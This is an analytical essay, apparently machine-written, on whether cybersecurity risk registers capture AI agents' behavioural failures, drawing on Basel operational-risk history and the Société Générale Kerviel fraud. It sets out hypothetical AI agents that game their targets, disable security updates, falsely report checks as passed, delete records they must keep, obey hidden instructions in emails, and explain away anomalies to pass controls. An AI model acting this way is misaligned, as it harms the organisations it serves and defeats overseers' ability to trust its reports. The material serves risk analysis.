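# Do cybersecurity risk registers miss behavioural failures of AI agents? Evidence from bank operational risk and from AI

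## What a risk register does, and what counts as a behavioural failure

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that could go wrong, with a category, owner, controls and rating for each. Banks, companies and government agencies keep registers so that managers who cannot follow every system themselves can still see which dangers need money and attention. Many of these organisations now have AI agents to add to their registers. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as databases, email accounts or payment systems, with little human intervention. Organisations often file AI risks under cybersecurity, a field whose specialists think first of attackers. But an agent can also do harm without an attacker, by pursuing the wrong goal, giving its users false information, or taking a destructive action that its permissions allowed. The question is whether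 filing AI risks under cybersecurity hides such failures from the people who manage them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations surveyed have had agents go beyond their intended scope. The figure may be too high because the Alliance is an industry association and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. A scope violation can also be trivial. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers another Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 67% of organisations had task-automation agents and that there was no single owner for decisions about what agents may access.

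Responsibility for AI risk as a whole is more clearly assigned. Turner's *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations* reports on a survey of 650 chief information security officers, the executives who run an organisation's cyber defences. Nearly all of them are now responsible for AI governance and risk management. They named the growing sophistication of attackers as their greatest risk.

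### One row of a register

In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) give a template for a cybersecurity risk register that describes each risk in a single field. The invented row below, for a bank, splits that field into the cause (what set the incident off), the event (what happened) and the impact (what harm it did).

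| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Cybersecurity |
| Cause | A fraudster hides instructions in an email to the bank's customer-service agent |
| Event | The agent pays refunds to customers who have no claim to them |
| Impact | Lost money, and staff time to recover it |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
| Control | A filter that screens incoming messages for hidden instructions |
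| Rating | Likelihood 0.4 × impact 0.7 = 28%, moderate |

The rating follows the sample register that Quinn and colleagues attach to their guidance, where 12% counts as low, 25% as moderate and 80% as high.

The split is useful when only one field changes. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, describes nearly the same event without a fraudster. A customer-service agent starts refunding every complaint without checking it, because refunds raise its "resolution rate", the measure of its success. The bank would lose the same money, but the filter would not prevent the loss, because no message contained anything to filter.

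An entry's category determines who hears about the risk. Quinn and colleagues say it lets an organisation merge related entries. The organisation passes entries up from single systems to the top of the enterprise, where executives see a short, prioritised profile instead of the full list. In the sample register for a whole enterprise, the chief information security officer owns the entry on outsiders tricking staff into giving up access, human resources owns staff shortages, and the head of sales owns the effect of tariffs. Whoever files the refund agent under cybersecurity therefore also chooses who presents its risk to executives.

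Categories also influence the choice of controls. One scheme that Quinn and colleagues suggest uses the names of NIST's families of security controls, such as Access Control. Ransomware goes under System and Information Integrity, and a lost workstation goes under System and Communications Protection. Each category therefore already indicates a kind of control, and an agent with a badly chosen measure of success has no obvious place in the scheme. The way a risk is identified then shapes the testing. Under the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, banks check that their controls suit the risks they have identified. If the identified cause is a fraudster, the testers will try to get a fraudulent message past the filter.

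Counting events also depends on how they are categorised. Banks sort their losses and near misses by a risk taxonomy, the set of categories a register uses for risks or losses, and treat simple counts as early warnings. They can also compare losses with their earlier ratings to check whether those ratings were accurate. Events in the wrong category distort both the counts and the comparisons, which leave out any event that has no category. The Basel Committee warns in a footnote that an inconsistent taxonomy makes a bank more likely to miss a risk or to leave nobody responsible for it.

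Several categories from bank regulation matter for AI. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Supervisors use a standard table to sort operational losses into seven top-level categories, called event types. Conduct risk and model risk each span several of these event types. Conduct risk is the risk of loss from how a firm treats customers or markets, such as mis-selling. Model risk is the risk of loss from a quantitative model that is wrong or wrongly used. A boundary event is a loss that a bank could count under more than one kind of risk. For example, if a loan defaults after a clerk failed to register the collateral, the loss is both a credit loss and an operational loss.

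The Basel Committee allows a bank to flag an operational exposure as partly or wholly a matter of conduct, model or cyber risk, so the refund agent could reasonably carry all three flags. Ownership of a risk is harder to share. Every row in the sample cybersecurity register has one principal owner, and only the ransomware row names a backup.

### Cyber risk and the picture of an attacker

Cyber risk is the risk of harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone without authority to have it, integrity when information becomes inaccurate or incomplete, and availability when authorised users cannot access what they need. In its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, classes any event that harms cyber security as a cyber incident, "whether resulting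 from malicious activity or not". Opinions had differed on whether to limit the term to malicious acts, but the Board kept the broad definition because most financial authorities already used it.

NIST's guidance is equally broad. Quinn and colleagues include natural disasters, technical failures and human error among the sources of threats, and one of their sample rows describes a portable workstation left in a taxi. The definition of cyber risk is therefore not limited to attacks.

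The focus on attackers comes from both the common use of the word "cyber" and the tools practitioners use. The Financial Stability Board notes that "cyber" usually has malicious overtones in the media and popular culture, and it defines a threat actor as someone believed to have malicious intent. Quinn and colleagues open with the rising frequency, creativity and severity of attacks, and they list ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, among their sources for finding threats. Their sample rows include accidents, but these are things that happen to a system, such as a storm cutting the line or an employee forgetting a machine. No row describes a system that runs as built and does the wrong thing.

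Whether the refund agent's case counts as a cyber incident depends on how broadly the term is read. The agent had authority to see the accounts, the ledger accurately shows what it paid out, and every system stayed up, so on a strict reading confidentiality, integrity and availability were all preserved. But the Financial Stability Board says cyber security can also involve other properties, including reliability, which it defines as consistent intended behaviour and results. A broader reading could include the case as a failure of reliability. The 2018 edition also counted breaches of security policies and acceptable-use policies as incidents, but the 2023 revision dropped them. An agent that deletes a customer database is a much easier case, because it harms availability whatever the reason.

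The glossary also defines an insider threat as a trusted entity that could use its access or knowledge to harm the organisation's assets. This definition fits AI agents well because it does not require malice and "entity" is not limited to humans.

### Failures that need no attacker

A behavioural failure is harm caused by what the AI system itself does, without an attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes malicious use of AI from malfunctions. Its glossary defines a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. By these definitions, the refund agent may be secure without being safe. GovTech also separates failures of the agent from manipulation by outsiders and from faulty tools. An agent that obeys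 a fraudster's hidden instructions would therefore count as manipulation.

Four kinds of behavioural failure matter most for a register, and they can overlap in a single incident.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Suppose a bank trains an agent to stop fraud in a year when all the fraud comes from abroad. The next year, the agent is still good at blocking foreign payments, but domestic fraudsters empty accounts. This failure is hard to spot because the agent performs well on every test that resembles its training.

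Specification gaming means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose; researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. For example, a bank might tell an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent might close them unread. The fault here lies in the instruction, whereas misgeneralisation can occur even when designers rewarded the right thing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, describes an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they force a restart. Better models may not fix the problem, as Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

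An AI system behaves deceptively when it gives false information about its actions, abilities or aims, or conceals them. For example, an agent that reconciles a bank's accounts might skip a check and report that the check passed. This definition applies whether or not the system has anything like an intention to deceive. A risk manager doesn't need to settle that question, because the false report does harm either way. It also makes the risk register less reliable, because the register relies on such reports for evidence.

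An unsafe agent action is a harmful action that an agent takes with access it legitimately has. *An agent with permission to clear out old files deletes loan records that the bank must keep by law.* The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case under behaviour risks, in which a malicious insider slips a request into a routine instruction and an update agent wipes the firewall logs because its permissions allow it. A careless colleague who only wanted to tidy the disk could have caused the same harm with the same instruction.

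### Four checks and three claims

Whether a register catches a failure comes down to four checks, which work as well for a human trader as for an AI agent.

1. *Is there a row for the failure?* A row for "refunds after a fraudulent email" does not cover refunds that follow from a bad measure of success.
2. *What evidence would open an entry?* A filter raises an alarm over a suspicious email. For the refund agent the first sign would be a rise in refunds, which somebody has to notice and regard as a possible fault.
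3. *Who owns it?* The owner needs the power to change the cause. A security chief can tighten the filter, but the customer-service department probably chose the agent's target.
4. *Does anyone count it?* If the bank books the refunds as ordinary customer costs, its loss data will show no incident.

The complaint that registers miss AI failures can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

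The simplest claim is that a risk register has no row for a behavioural failure. Anyone with access to the register can check this by reading it, and the claim is false for some registers. GovTech publishes a register for AI agents that lists 46 risks, including "Insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI that most agents run on).

Another claim is that the register has a row for the risk, but nobody looks at it. The rating never changes, nobody tests the control, and staff close the alerts one by one. Detecting this takes committee minutes, test results and the history of the alerts, because the register itself doesn't show it. A new category would not help much, because people can neglect the new row too.

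The remaining claim is that the category leads risk owners to choose controls for the wrong cause. The register lists the risk, but a diligent owner spends money on keeping fraudsters out and leaves the agent's target unchanged. The strongest evidence would be a loss that occurred while every listed control worked as designed.

The Australian Signals Directorate offers a serious reply to this third claim. It advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are IT systems and that established principles still apply. Some security controls work whatever causes the failure. A limit on what the agent may pay out restrains it equally whether a fraudster has fooled it or it is chasing its own target. But organisations do not always use such limits. The Paypers reported a survey in which, when an agent exceeded its scope, 38%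 of respondents required human approval, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically. A limit also has to match the failure. If the bank caps each refund at £50, an agent can still refund every complaint without exceeding the cap.

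## The Basel table of operational losses

Banks have always lost money to fraud, clerical mistakes, lawsuits and broken machines, but until the late 1990s bank supervisors had no separate category for these losses. Supervisors require each bank to hold capital, which is its own funds that can absorb unexpected losses. The international capital rules began with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In 1988 the Basel Committee set a minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In 1996 it let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for market risk, the risk that prices move against what the bank holds. "Operational risk" was a name for any risk outside these two categories.

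In *The Invention of Operational Risk*, Power (2003), a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, traces how this leftover category acquired its own rules. He looked through the annual reports of an informal sample of ten large banks and found only two that had mentioned operational risk before 1998. By the time the Basel Committee published its first proposals for new capital rules in June 1999, the subject had books, conferences and a new job title, operational risk manager.

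The creation of operational risk as a category is usually traced to Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, had lost more than £800 million on futures contracts and hidden the losses from London. Power argues that this account reverses the order of events. The Basel Committee was already rethinking its 1988 rules, and the new category later allowed people to reinterpret Barings as an operational failure. Leeson lost much of the money because Japanese share prices fell, so an accountant could also have called it a market loss. Calling it operational shifts attention from share prices to the managers who left a trader unchecked. Power adds that Barings itself could not recognise its weak controls as abnormal before the collapse.

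### The definition and the seven event types

The Basel Committee published the Basel II rules as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004). The chapter on operational risk, which Better Regulation reproduces as *V. Operational Risk*, covers losses from failed processes, people and systems and from external events. It includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

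Under these exclusions, if a bank pays a fine for misleading its customers and a third of them then leave, the fine is an operational loss but the lost business is not. The Committee wrote "direct or indirect loss" in a 2001 draft, but only "loss" in the final text. *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk* (Moosa, 2007) lists the losses that banks were to record: write-downs, penalties, legal payments, compensation to customers, failed claims on third parties and lost physical assets. The list leaves out near misses, in which something goes wrong but costs nothing.

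The definition of operational risk lists causes. To count losses, supervisors also needed a list of events, which they got from the banking industry. Cech's *Event horizon* traces this list to an industry task force that reported in May 2001. The list became a table of seven event types.

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides positions that nobody authorised |
| External fraud | A stranger forges a cheque or hacks into the bank |
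| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells customers a product that does not suit them |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops payments for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount |

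The Basel Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003) split the seven types into 20 sub-categories, which matter most for technology. Hacking and the theft of information come under external fraud, in a sub-category called systems security. A crashed server comes under business disruption and system failures. Errors in a bank's models come under clients, products and business practices, as a kind of product flaw. To find out what its computers had cost it, a bank would have to add up entries from at least three rows.

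Intent also affects the choice of row, because internal fraud covers only deliberate acts, such as cheating the bank or getting round its rules. This makes an AI agent's losses hard to classify. In the case of the refund agent with the badly chosen measure of success, the bank could hardly prove intent, and the software did not break down. The bank would most likely file the losses under execution, delivery and process management, next to mistyped amounts and missed deadlines. Someone reading that row would learn almost nothing about why the agent overpaid.

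### Losses that are also credit or market losses

Basel II assigns a boundary event to a capital charge based on whether it leads to a credit loss or a market loss. If an operational failure leads to a loan loss of the sort that banks had traditionally kept in their credit databases, the bank treats it as credit risk when calculating capital and leaves it out of the operational risk charge. The bank must still flag material losses of this kind in its internal database of operational losses. If an operational failure leads to a market loss, the bank treats it as operational risk when calculating capital.

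Suppose a borrower uses forged payslips to get a £200,000 mortgage from a bank. He later stops paying, and the bank sells the house for £150,000, losing £50,000. By the definition this is an operational loss, because an outsider deceived the bank and nobody checked with the employer. The event type is external fraud, or internal fraud if the loan officer took part. But the bank lost the money through a defaulted loan, so the whole £50,000 counts as credit risk when the bank calculates its capital. If the bank considers the sum material, its operational risk team should also record it, flagged to exclude it from the operational risk capital calculation.

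Suppose a clerk buys 100,000 shares when the customer wanted 10,000, and the price drops before anyone notices. If the bank loses £50,000 on the surplus shares, the loss counts as operational risk for capital purposes, even though the bank would have made a profit had the price gone up. Leeson's losses would also count as operational risk.

The flag is the weak point in the mortgage case because the bank's first sign of trouble is a missed payment, which looks the same whether the borrower forged his payslips or lost his job. The case goes to the staff who recover bad debts. Unless one of them rechecks the payslips, the bank records the forgery as an ordinary bad loan, and the people who could tighten the checks never hear about it.

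The Committee had an early hint that banks could not easily trace such losses. In its first collection of loss data, covering 1998 to 2000, it asked 30 banks to mark the operational losses that they also held in their credit or market risk databases. The Basel Committee's *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* (2002) reports that almost none of them answered, even though a number of banks had complained about double counting. This is weak evidence about the flags, which came later, and the Committee itself wondered whether it had worded the question badly. Power suggests that managers also had a motive to present operational losses as credit or market losses, because reporting an operational loss could raise their department's capital charge.

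### What the banks counted

The 30 banks in the first collection reported about 27,000 losses, but only six considered their data fully comprehensive. The Committee needed better figures because it wanted banks to calculate operational risk capital with their own models, an option it has since withdrawn. It repeated the exercise in 2002, when 89 banks in 19 countries reported their losses for 2001. It ran another collection in 2008, in which 121 banks in 17 countries took part and 119 supplied loss data.

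The table below gives each event type's share of the number of losses and of the money lost. The 2002 figures come from Moosa, who leaves about 1% unclassified. The 2008 figures come from the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) and are based on yearly averages. The two years are only roughly comparable because the Committee used a threshold of €10,000 for many of its 2002 tables and €20,000 for these 2008 figures.

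| Event type | 2002, share of number | 2002, share of value | 2008, share of number | 2008, share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 3% | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| External fraud | 43% | 16% | 26% | 8% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 9% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 7% | 13% | 18% | 52% |
| Damage to physical assets | 1% | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
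| Execution, delivery and process management | 35% | 29% | 31% | 25% |

Single events can greatly change these shares. Damage to physical assets accounted for 24% of the money lost in the 2002 collection (the Basel Committee later put the share at 29%) and almost none in 2008, largely because the 2002 collection included losses from the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Local law also matters. Among the Brazilian and Indian banks, employment losses were the most frequent type in 2008, because of labour lawsuits in Brazil.

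External fraud fell from 43% of losses to 26%, probably because banks began to record other kinds of loss rather than because there was less fraud. The Basel Committee suggests that many banks already kept records of external fraud before they set up a programme for operational losses in general, which would partly explain why fraud dominated the early data.

Clients, products and business practices made up 18% of losses by number in 2008 but more than half by value, because a few firms had very large losses. At the median bank, the execution, delivery and process management category cost more. Across all categories, banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The 1.6% of losses that were €20,000 or more made up 90% of the total value, and the 20 largest made up almost 30%.

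System failures account for a very small share of losses in both years. One likely reason is that the Committee asked only for direct losses. When a bank's payment system goes down for a day, much of the cost is lost income and customer goodwill, which are not direct losses. The small share is therefore poor evidence that technology was safe.

The banks also sent little information about why losses happened. In 2008 the Basel Committee asked for the dates of each loss, its business line and event type, the amount, and what the bank had recovered, but listed no field for its cause. The first collection had an optional field for the kind of impact, such as a write-down, but the Committee dropped it in 2002.

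### Power's argument, set against the figures

Power calls definitions of risk "attention-directing devices", because managers look for the things that a definition names and assign people to deal with them. Drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, he suggests that the limits of operational risk partly reflect whom a bank could sensibly blame. A bank could sensibly blame its head of information security for a failed computer system but not for poor marketing, so operational risk tends to include system failures and exclude bad marketing.

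Once a bank has a definition, it has to find data that fits it. Power observes that organisations tend to collect the data their existing systems can produce, which may not be the data they need. Banks most need data on rare catastrophes, but few have had one, and those that did have usually changed their controls since. Every bank has plenty of data on processing errors and card fraud. Lawyers and auditors inside the bank also tend to define an error in terms of the work they already do. As a result, a category that gained prominence from disasters such as Barings came to be, in daily practice, about frequent small and medium-sized losses. Power's *The invention of operational risk* (2005) is the journal article of the same name.

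The Committee's figures support much of this argument. The early dominance of external fraud illustrates how banks collected the data they could. Internal fraud, the category that includes Leeson's case, accounted for only 4% of losses by number and 6% by value in 2008, and the median bank had recorded no loss of €10 million or more.

For losses of that size, banks relied on scenarios, which are estimates by a bank's own staff of how often something might happen and what it would cost. When the Basel Committee combined scenarios with real losses, scenarios made up 94% of the entries above €10 million at the median bank. This partly answers Power, because a bank that writes scenarios has not forgotten rare disasters. But a scenario can only cover a disaster that someone at the bank thought of. If nobody had imagined a trader like Leeson, the bank would have had neither a past loss nor a scenario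 to learn from.

The 2008 collection also complicates the claim about small losses. Banks counted millions of them, but a modest number of cases involving clients and products accounted for most of the money lost. Supervisors could see this only because banks had sorted their losses into the same categories. Power had noticed the start of this pattern in 2003, when he wrote that fines for mis-selling were giving operational risk a "non-Barings flavour".

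### Owners, shared data and unclear rows

Power still credits the category of operational risk with changing how banks are run. In the 1990s, internal auditors gained influence that they could not have expected a decade earlier. In a Basel Committee survey of 30 banks in 1998, half had appointed an operational risk manager who was independent of the business lines. At the Royal Bank of Scotland, the head of operational risk reported to the director of group risk, alongside the heads of credit and market risk. Senior managers and boards also became involved, because the scandals at Barings and the Japanese bank Daiwa included failures of oversight at the top. Some of these changes happened before the seven event types existed, so the category and the prospect of new capital rules deserve more of the credit than the table does.

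The table made it easier to find an owner for each loss. Moosa links lawsuits to the legal department, compensation claims to human resources, system failures to IT, failed settlements to the treasury and errors in the books to accounts. This works well when the department that deals with a loss can also prevent it. It works less well for a lawsuit over a badly designed product, because the lawyers can settle the claim but somebody else has to change the product.

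The common rows helped most with sharing data. Large losses are so rare that a bank can learn little from its own history, so banks pool their records. Thirlwell (2003), in *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)*, describes a database at the British Bankers' Association that had collected losses from some 30 international banks for more than three years. According to Moosa, its organisers left out near misses because they were hard to quantify. ORX, an association through which banks exchange loss data, now has records going back more than two decades. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* lists 65,411 losses for 2023, averaging €231,651. More than half of them, 36,811, were frauds, so frequent fraud still filled much of the database two decades after Power wrote. Many of these frauds were small, although banks report only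 those above €20,000.

Pooling works only if different banks put similar losses in the same event category, and practitioners complained that the boundaries between categories were unclear. McLenaghen, in *The data puddle challenge*, calls this the worst problem with the taxonomies then in use. In Moosa's version of the table, for example, insider trading is internal fraud if an employee trades for himself, but it comes under clients, products and business practices if he trades on the firm's account. The trades could be identical, and an investigator might not know at first who was meant to profit.

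Fraud is also hard to classify. Moosa points out that the word has no exact legal or regulatory meaning, and that a bank can commit a fraud, be its victim or merely be the vehicle for it. When a bank cheats its customers, the customers bear the original loss, and the bank's own loss comes later as a fine or a settlement. One bank might record that payment as fraud and another as a business practice. If both report to a shared database, the totals for each row will partly reflect how the banks classify their losses.

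Despite these complaints, McLenaghen found that banks and industry associations had generally kept their own schemes close to Basel's. They had a practical reason, since a bank that changes the rows of its table can no longer easily compare this year's losses with last year's or with those of other banks.

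## Société Générale, 2008: warnings that each control team closed

The Basel table has a category, internal fraud, that clearly covers a trader who hides unauthorised positions. Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, moved to the Basel II rules on 1 January 2008, according to the French finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008). Less than three weeks later, the bank discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden bets of €49 billion on European share prices. The limit for his whole desk was €125 million. The bank lost €4.9 billion, although its staff had been asking him about odd trades for more than a year.

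Most of the detail comes from *Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal auditors. They were investigating their own employer, and they could not question Kerviel's assistant, because of a criminal investigation, or his former manager, who had left. PwC (2008), an accounting firm hired by a committee of the board, reviewed the controls but took the auditors' facts as its starting point. France's banking supervisor, the Commission bancaire, carried out its own inspection, reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). As Revue Banque points out, the supervisor punished weak internal controls and did not rule on whether there had been a fraud.

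### How the positions stayed hidden

Kerviel dealt in turbo warrants, which let customers bet on share prices while the bank put up most of the money. He had to cover each warrant by buying or selling shares or futures (contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date), so that price changes would have little effect on the bank. His managers therefore watched the desk's net position, its purchases minus its sales.

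Suppose a trader buys €1 billion of futures on a share index and then records a sale of €1 billion that never took place. The recorded net position is zero, so the desk appears to be within its limit. But if the index falls by 5%, the bank loses €50 million, because the invented sale earns nothing to offset the loss.

Société Générale's auditors found 947 invented trades that hid real positions. Kerviel also had to hide his profits, which were far too large for his job. He recorded 115 transactions in which he pretended to buy and sell the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 and selling them at €53, an invented loss of €22.7 million. He also hid profits with at least nine false adjustments to his results. The bank checked such adjustments only at the end of the month.

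An invented trade could not last long, because the bank would eventually ask the other party to confirm it. Kerviel chose trades that the bank confirmed late or not at all, cancelled them before it sought confirmation, and entered new ones. He knew the procedures because he had once worked in the middle office, the department that checks trades and monitors risks. When someone questioned him, he gave false explanations and forged seven emails to support them.

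The auditors found no case where he used a colleague's login without that person's knowledge. Traders on his desk had very wide rights to create, change and delete trades. Only assistants were meant to post the adjustments, but the software let traders post them too.

| Date | Size of the hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million, in shares of the insurer Allianz |
| August 2006 | About €140 million, in shares |
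| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, in index futures |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, after a return to zero in August |
| 31 December 2007 | Zero |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion |

In 2007 Kerviel mostly bet that share prices would fall, and he made €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet that they would rise. The bank sold the futures between 21 and 23 January, in a sharply falling market, and lost €6.4 billion. After subtracting the 2007 profit, the net loss was €4.9 billion.

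### What each team had to check

The auditors defined an alert as any email exchange in which a control team had noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. They found 74, the earliest from June 2006. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. The auditors could not link the other ten to it, so saying that the bank ignored 74 warnings of fraud would be an exaggeration.

| Control | Alerts | What staff had to do | Why the alert went no further |
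|---|---|---|---|
| Traders' system against the back office, which settles trades | 10 | Clear trades that had not passed from one to the other | Staff did not test Kerviel's answers or tell their superiors |
| Traders' results against the accounts | 13 | Explain the differences each month | Staff accepted unlikely corrections, and managers who heard of them did not react |
| New entries | 6 | Match the details of a trade to its documents | Staff did not test the answers |
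| Settlement and clearing | 4 | Remove discrepancies | A correction or promised cancellation was enough |
| Brokers' fees | 1 | Match fees to invoices | The size of the fees was outside the task |
| The bank's books against a subsidiary's | 5 | Ask the operations department for an explanation | Operations blamed a wrongly entered counterparty |
| Accounting balances | 7 | Confirm that internal data explained the balances | The review required nothing more |
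| Market risk limits | 25 | Report a breach and see that the figure returned to normal | Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades |
| Exposure to other firms | 2 | Pass on the alert and obtain an explanation | The support team did not try to understand the answer |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Calculate how much capital the bank needed | This alert exposed the fraud |

Many of these tasks ended once two sets of records agreed. Kerviel could make them agree by cancelling a trade, as an honest trader would after a typing mistake. The cancellation completed the team's task and removed the sign of trouble. PwC found that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether its explanation was true.

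His answers were plausible partly because mistakes were common. Even the auditors say a few of the cancelled trades on their list may have been honest errors. Some oddities were small, such as a trade due to mature on a Saturday, but in June 2007 accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and a subsidiary's. They accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty.

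In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex also sent two letters questioning Kerviel's trading. One mentioned the purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager, who did not react.

Kerviel's invented trades could not hide the deposits that his real futures required. In early November 2007 his trading accounted for up to 60% of the net deposits that his division owed through its broker in Frankfurt. The team that supplied the deposits received daily figures for each account, but its job was to cover the total, and it did not know that one account served only Kerviel's trading. A monthly spreadsheet showed the cost of the deposits, but it went to a manager five levels above him and not to the two managers closest to him, who could have seen that the figure made no sense.

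### The alert that worked

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight fake contracts with a subsidiary. In early January he changed the contracts to name an outside broker instead, and on 7 January the risk department's system showed a huge exposure to the broker. An employee in the support team asked him about it and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the contracts on 9 January. The next day the exposure disappeared from the system, and the risk department closed the matter.

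The accountants who calculated the bank's regulatory capital were using data they had received on 8 January, which still included the trades. On 15 January their result was far too high. Kerviel could not fix this by cancelling the trades, because he had already done so and the accountants still needed to know how to treat them. His explanations circulated among several departments for three days, and he eventually named another bank as the true counterparty. On Saturday 19 January Société Générale checked with that bank and learned that the trades were fictitious.

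### Which of the four checks failed

The supervisors' table had a row for this kind of failure. The bank also seems to have had the danger in mind, because it required traders to take holidays, during which a colleague covering for them may notice what they have hidden. Kerviel avoided taking holidays, and a senior manager raised this with him four times but accepted his excuses.

The check on evidence failed because staff saw many oddities but their procedures did not tell them when to suspect fraud. The Commission bancaire found that staff were not alert enough to fraud and that detecting it should have been an explicit part of their job.

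Another problem was that no control team was responsible for working out what Kerviel was doing overall. Each team was responsible for its own discrepancies, and the operations teams were organised by product. Kerviel's managers were responsible for understanding his overall activity, but they did not do so.

The bank also did not count alerts by trader, so nobody knew the total until the auditors counted them. The *Rapport au Premier ministre* lists tracking each trader's cancellations among the controls that might have been decisive. Counting would still have produced many false alarms. When the auditors searched the bank's other trading activities for similar signs, they had to examine 315 people, none of whom had used Kerviel's methods.

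### Supervision, incentives and understaffing

Weak supervision explains much of why the fraud went undetected. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. During those months, the hidden position grew from under €1 billion to more than €5 billion. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not consult the database of each day's trades, which the auditors believe would have exposed the fraud. A manager could also have questioned Kerviel's earnings without a risk taxonomy. He declared €43 million for 2007, six times as much as the year before, and attributed €25 million of it to trading in competitors' warrants, which the auditors estimate had earned him about €3 million.

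Kerviel has always insisted that his superiors knew. They denied it, and the bank's auditors concluded that his superiors had not known the size of his positions or how he hid them. Mediapart describes a report that found their ignorance barely plausible, given the number of alerts. If they did know, a better taxonomy would have done little to change their behaviour.

Incentives help explain why Kerviel kept going. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) puts his bonus for 2006 at €60,000. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and obtained €300,000. The auditors found no sign that he had embezzled money. His managers may also have been reluctant to question someone who brought in 59% of his desk's trading earnings, but this is a guess. Incentives are a weaker explanation for why accountants and back-office staff accepted his answers, since they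 had no obvious share in his profits.

Throughout 2007 the middle office also had too few people to do the checking, and trading volumes had doubled in a year. Busy people are more likely to accept the first answer that lets them finish a task. The shortage resulted partly from how the bank had classified its risks. The Commission bancaire found that extra staff had gone mainly to activities the bank considered more complex and risky. Internal auditors had already recommended tighter controls on changed and cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to act because it underestimated the operational risk in activities with little market risk. Kerviel's managers thought turbo warrants carried the lowest operational risk of all.

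### What is left for classification to explain

The bank's limits on net positions are the best evidence that its risk categories affected its controls. The bank defended them as a suitable way to monitor market risk. The Commission accepted that they might be, but objected that they could not reveal very large transactions, which carry their own operational risk. It also found that several procedures designed for market risk had let the concealment go unnoticed. The bank was watching for traders who openly took too much market risk, and had few defences against one who entered false trades.

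This case supports the claim that a category can lead to controls that address the wrong cause. The auditors found only three lapses by control staff, so most of the listed controls worked as designed while the loss grew. But this was the bank's assessment of itself, and the Commission judged that the control teams had not investigated thoroughly enough. The trader's managers had also neglected checks that were part of their job.

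The risk already had a name, so adding a row for it to the risk register would not have helped much. The remedies in Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) include new controls, such as limits on the full value of positions and checks on cancelled trades, and a new body to own the risk, with responsibility for trading security across departments.

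One security measure that could have helped was the bank's project to stop traders from entering their own trades, but it had not yet reached Kerviel's desk. Stronger identification was less relevant, because a fingerprint reader would still have let Kerviel in. In February 2008 the bank nevertheless listed stronger identification, such as biometrics, first among its remedies, although its auditors had found no proof of improper access in seven suspected cases.

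Classification therefore explains only part of the loss, since an attentive manager could have caught Kerviel under the existing scheme. It does help explain why so few people checked his desk, and why the control teams treated questions about one man as separate bookkeeping problems. An AI agent with valid access could pass the same kind of control, even without Kerviel's motives, if it gave a plausible explanation for each odd entry, because staff who test records one at a time would close each query. A question to another bank, whose answer did not depend on Kerviel's word, finally exposed him.

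## Mis-selling and benchmark rigging: the largest operational losses

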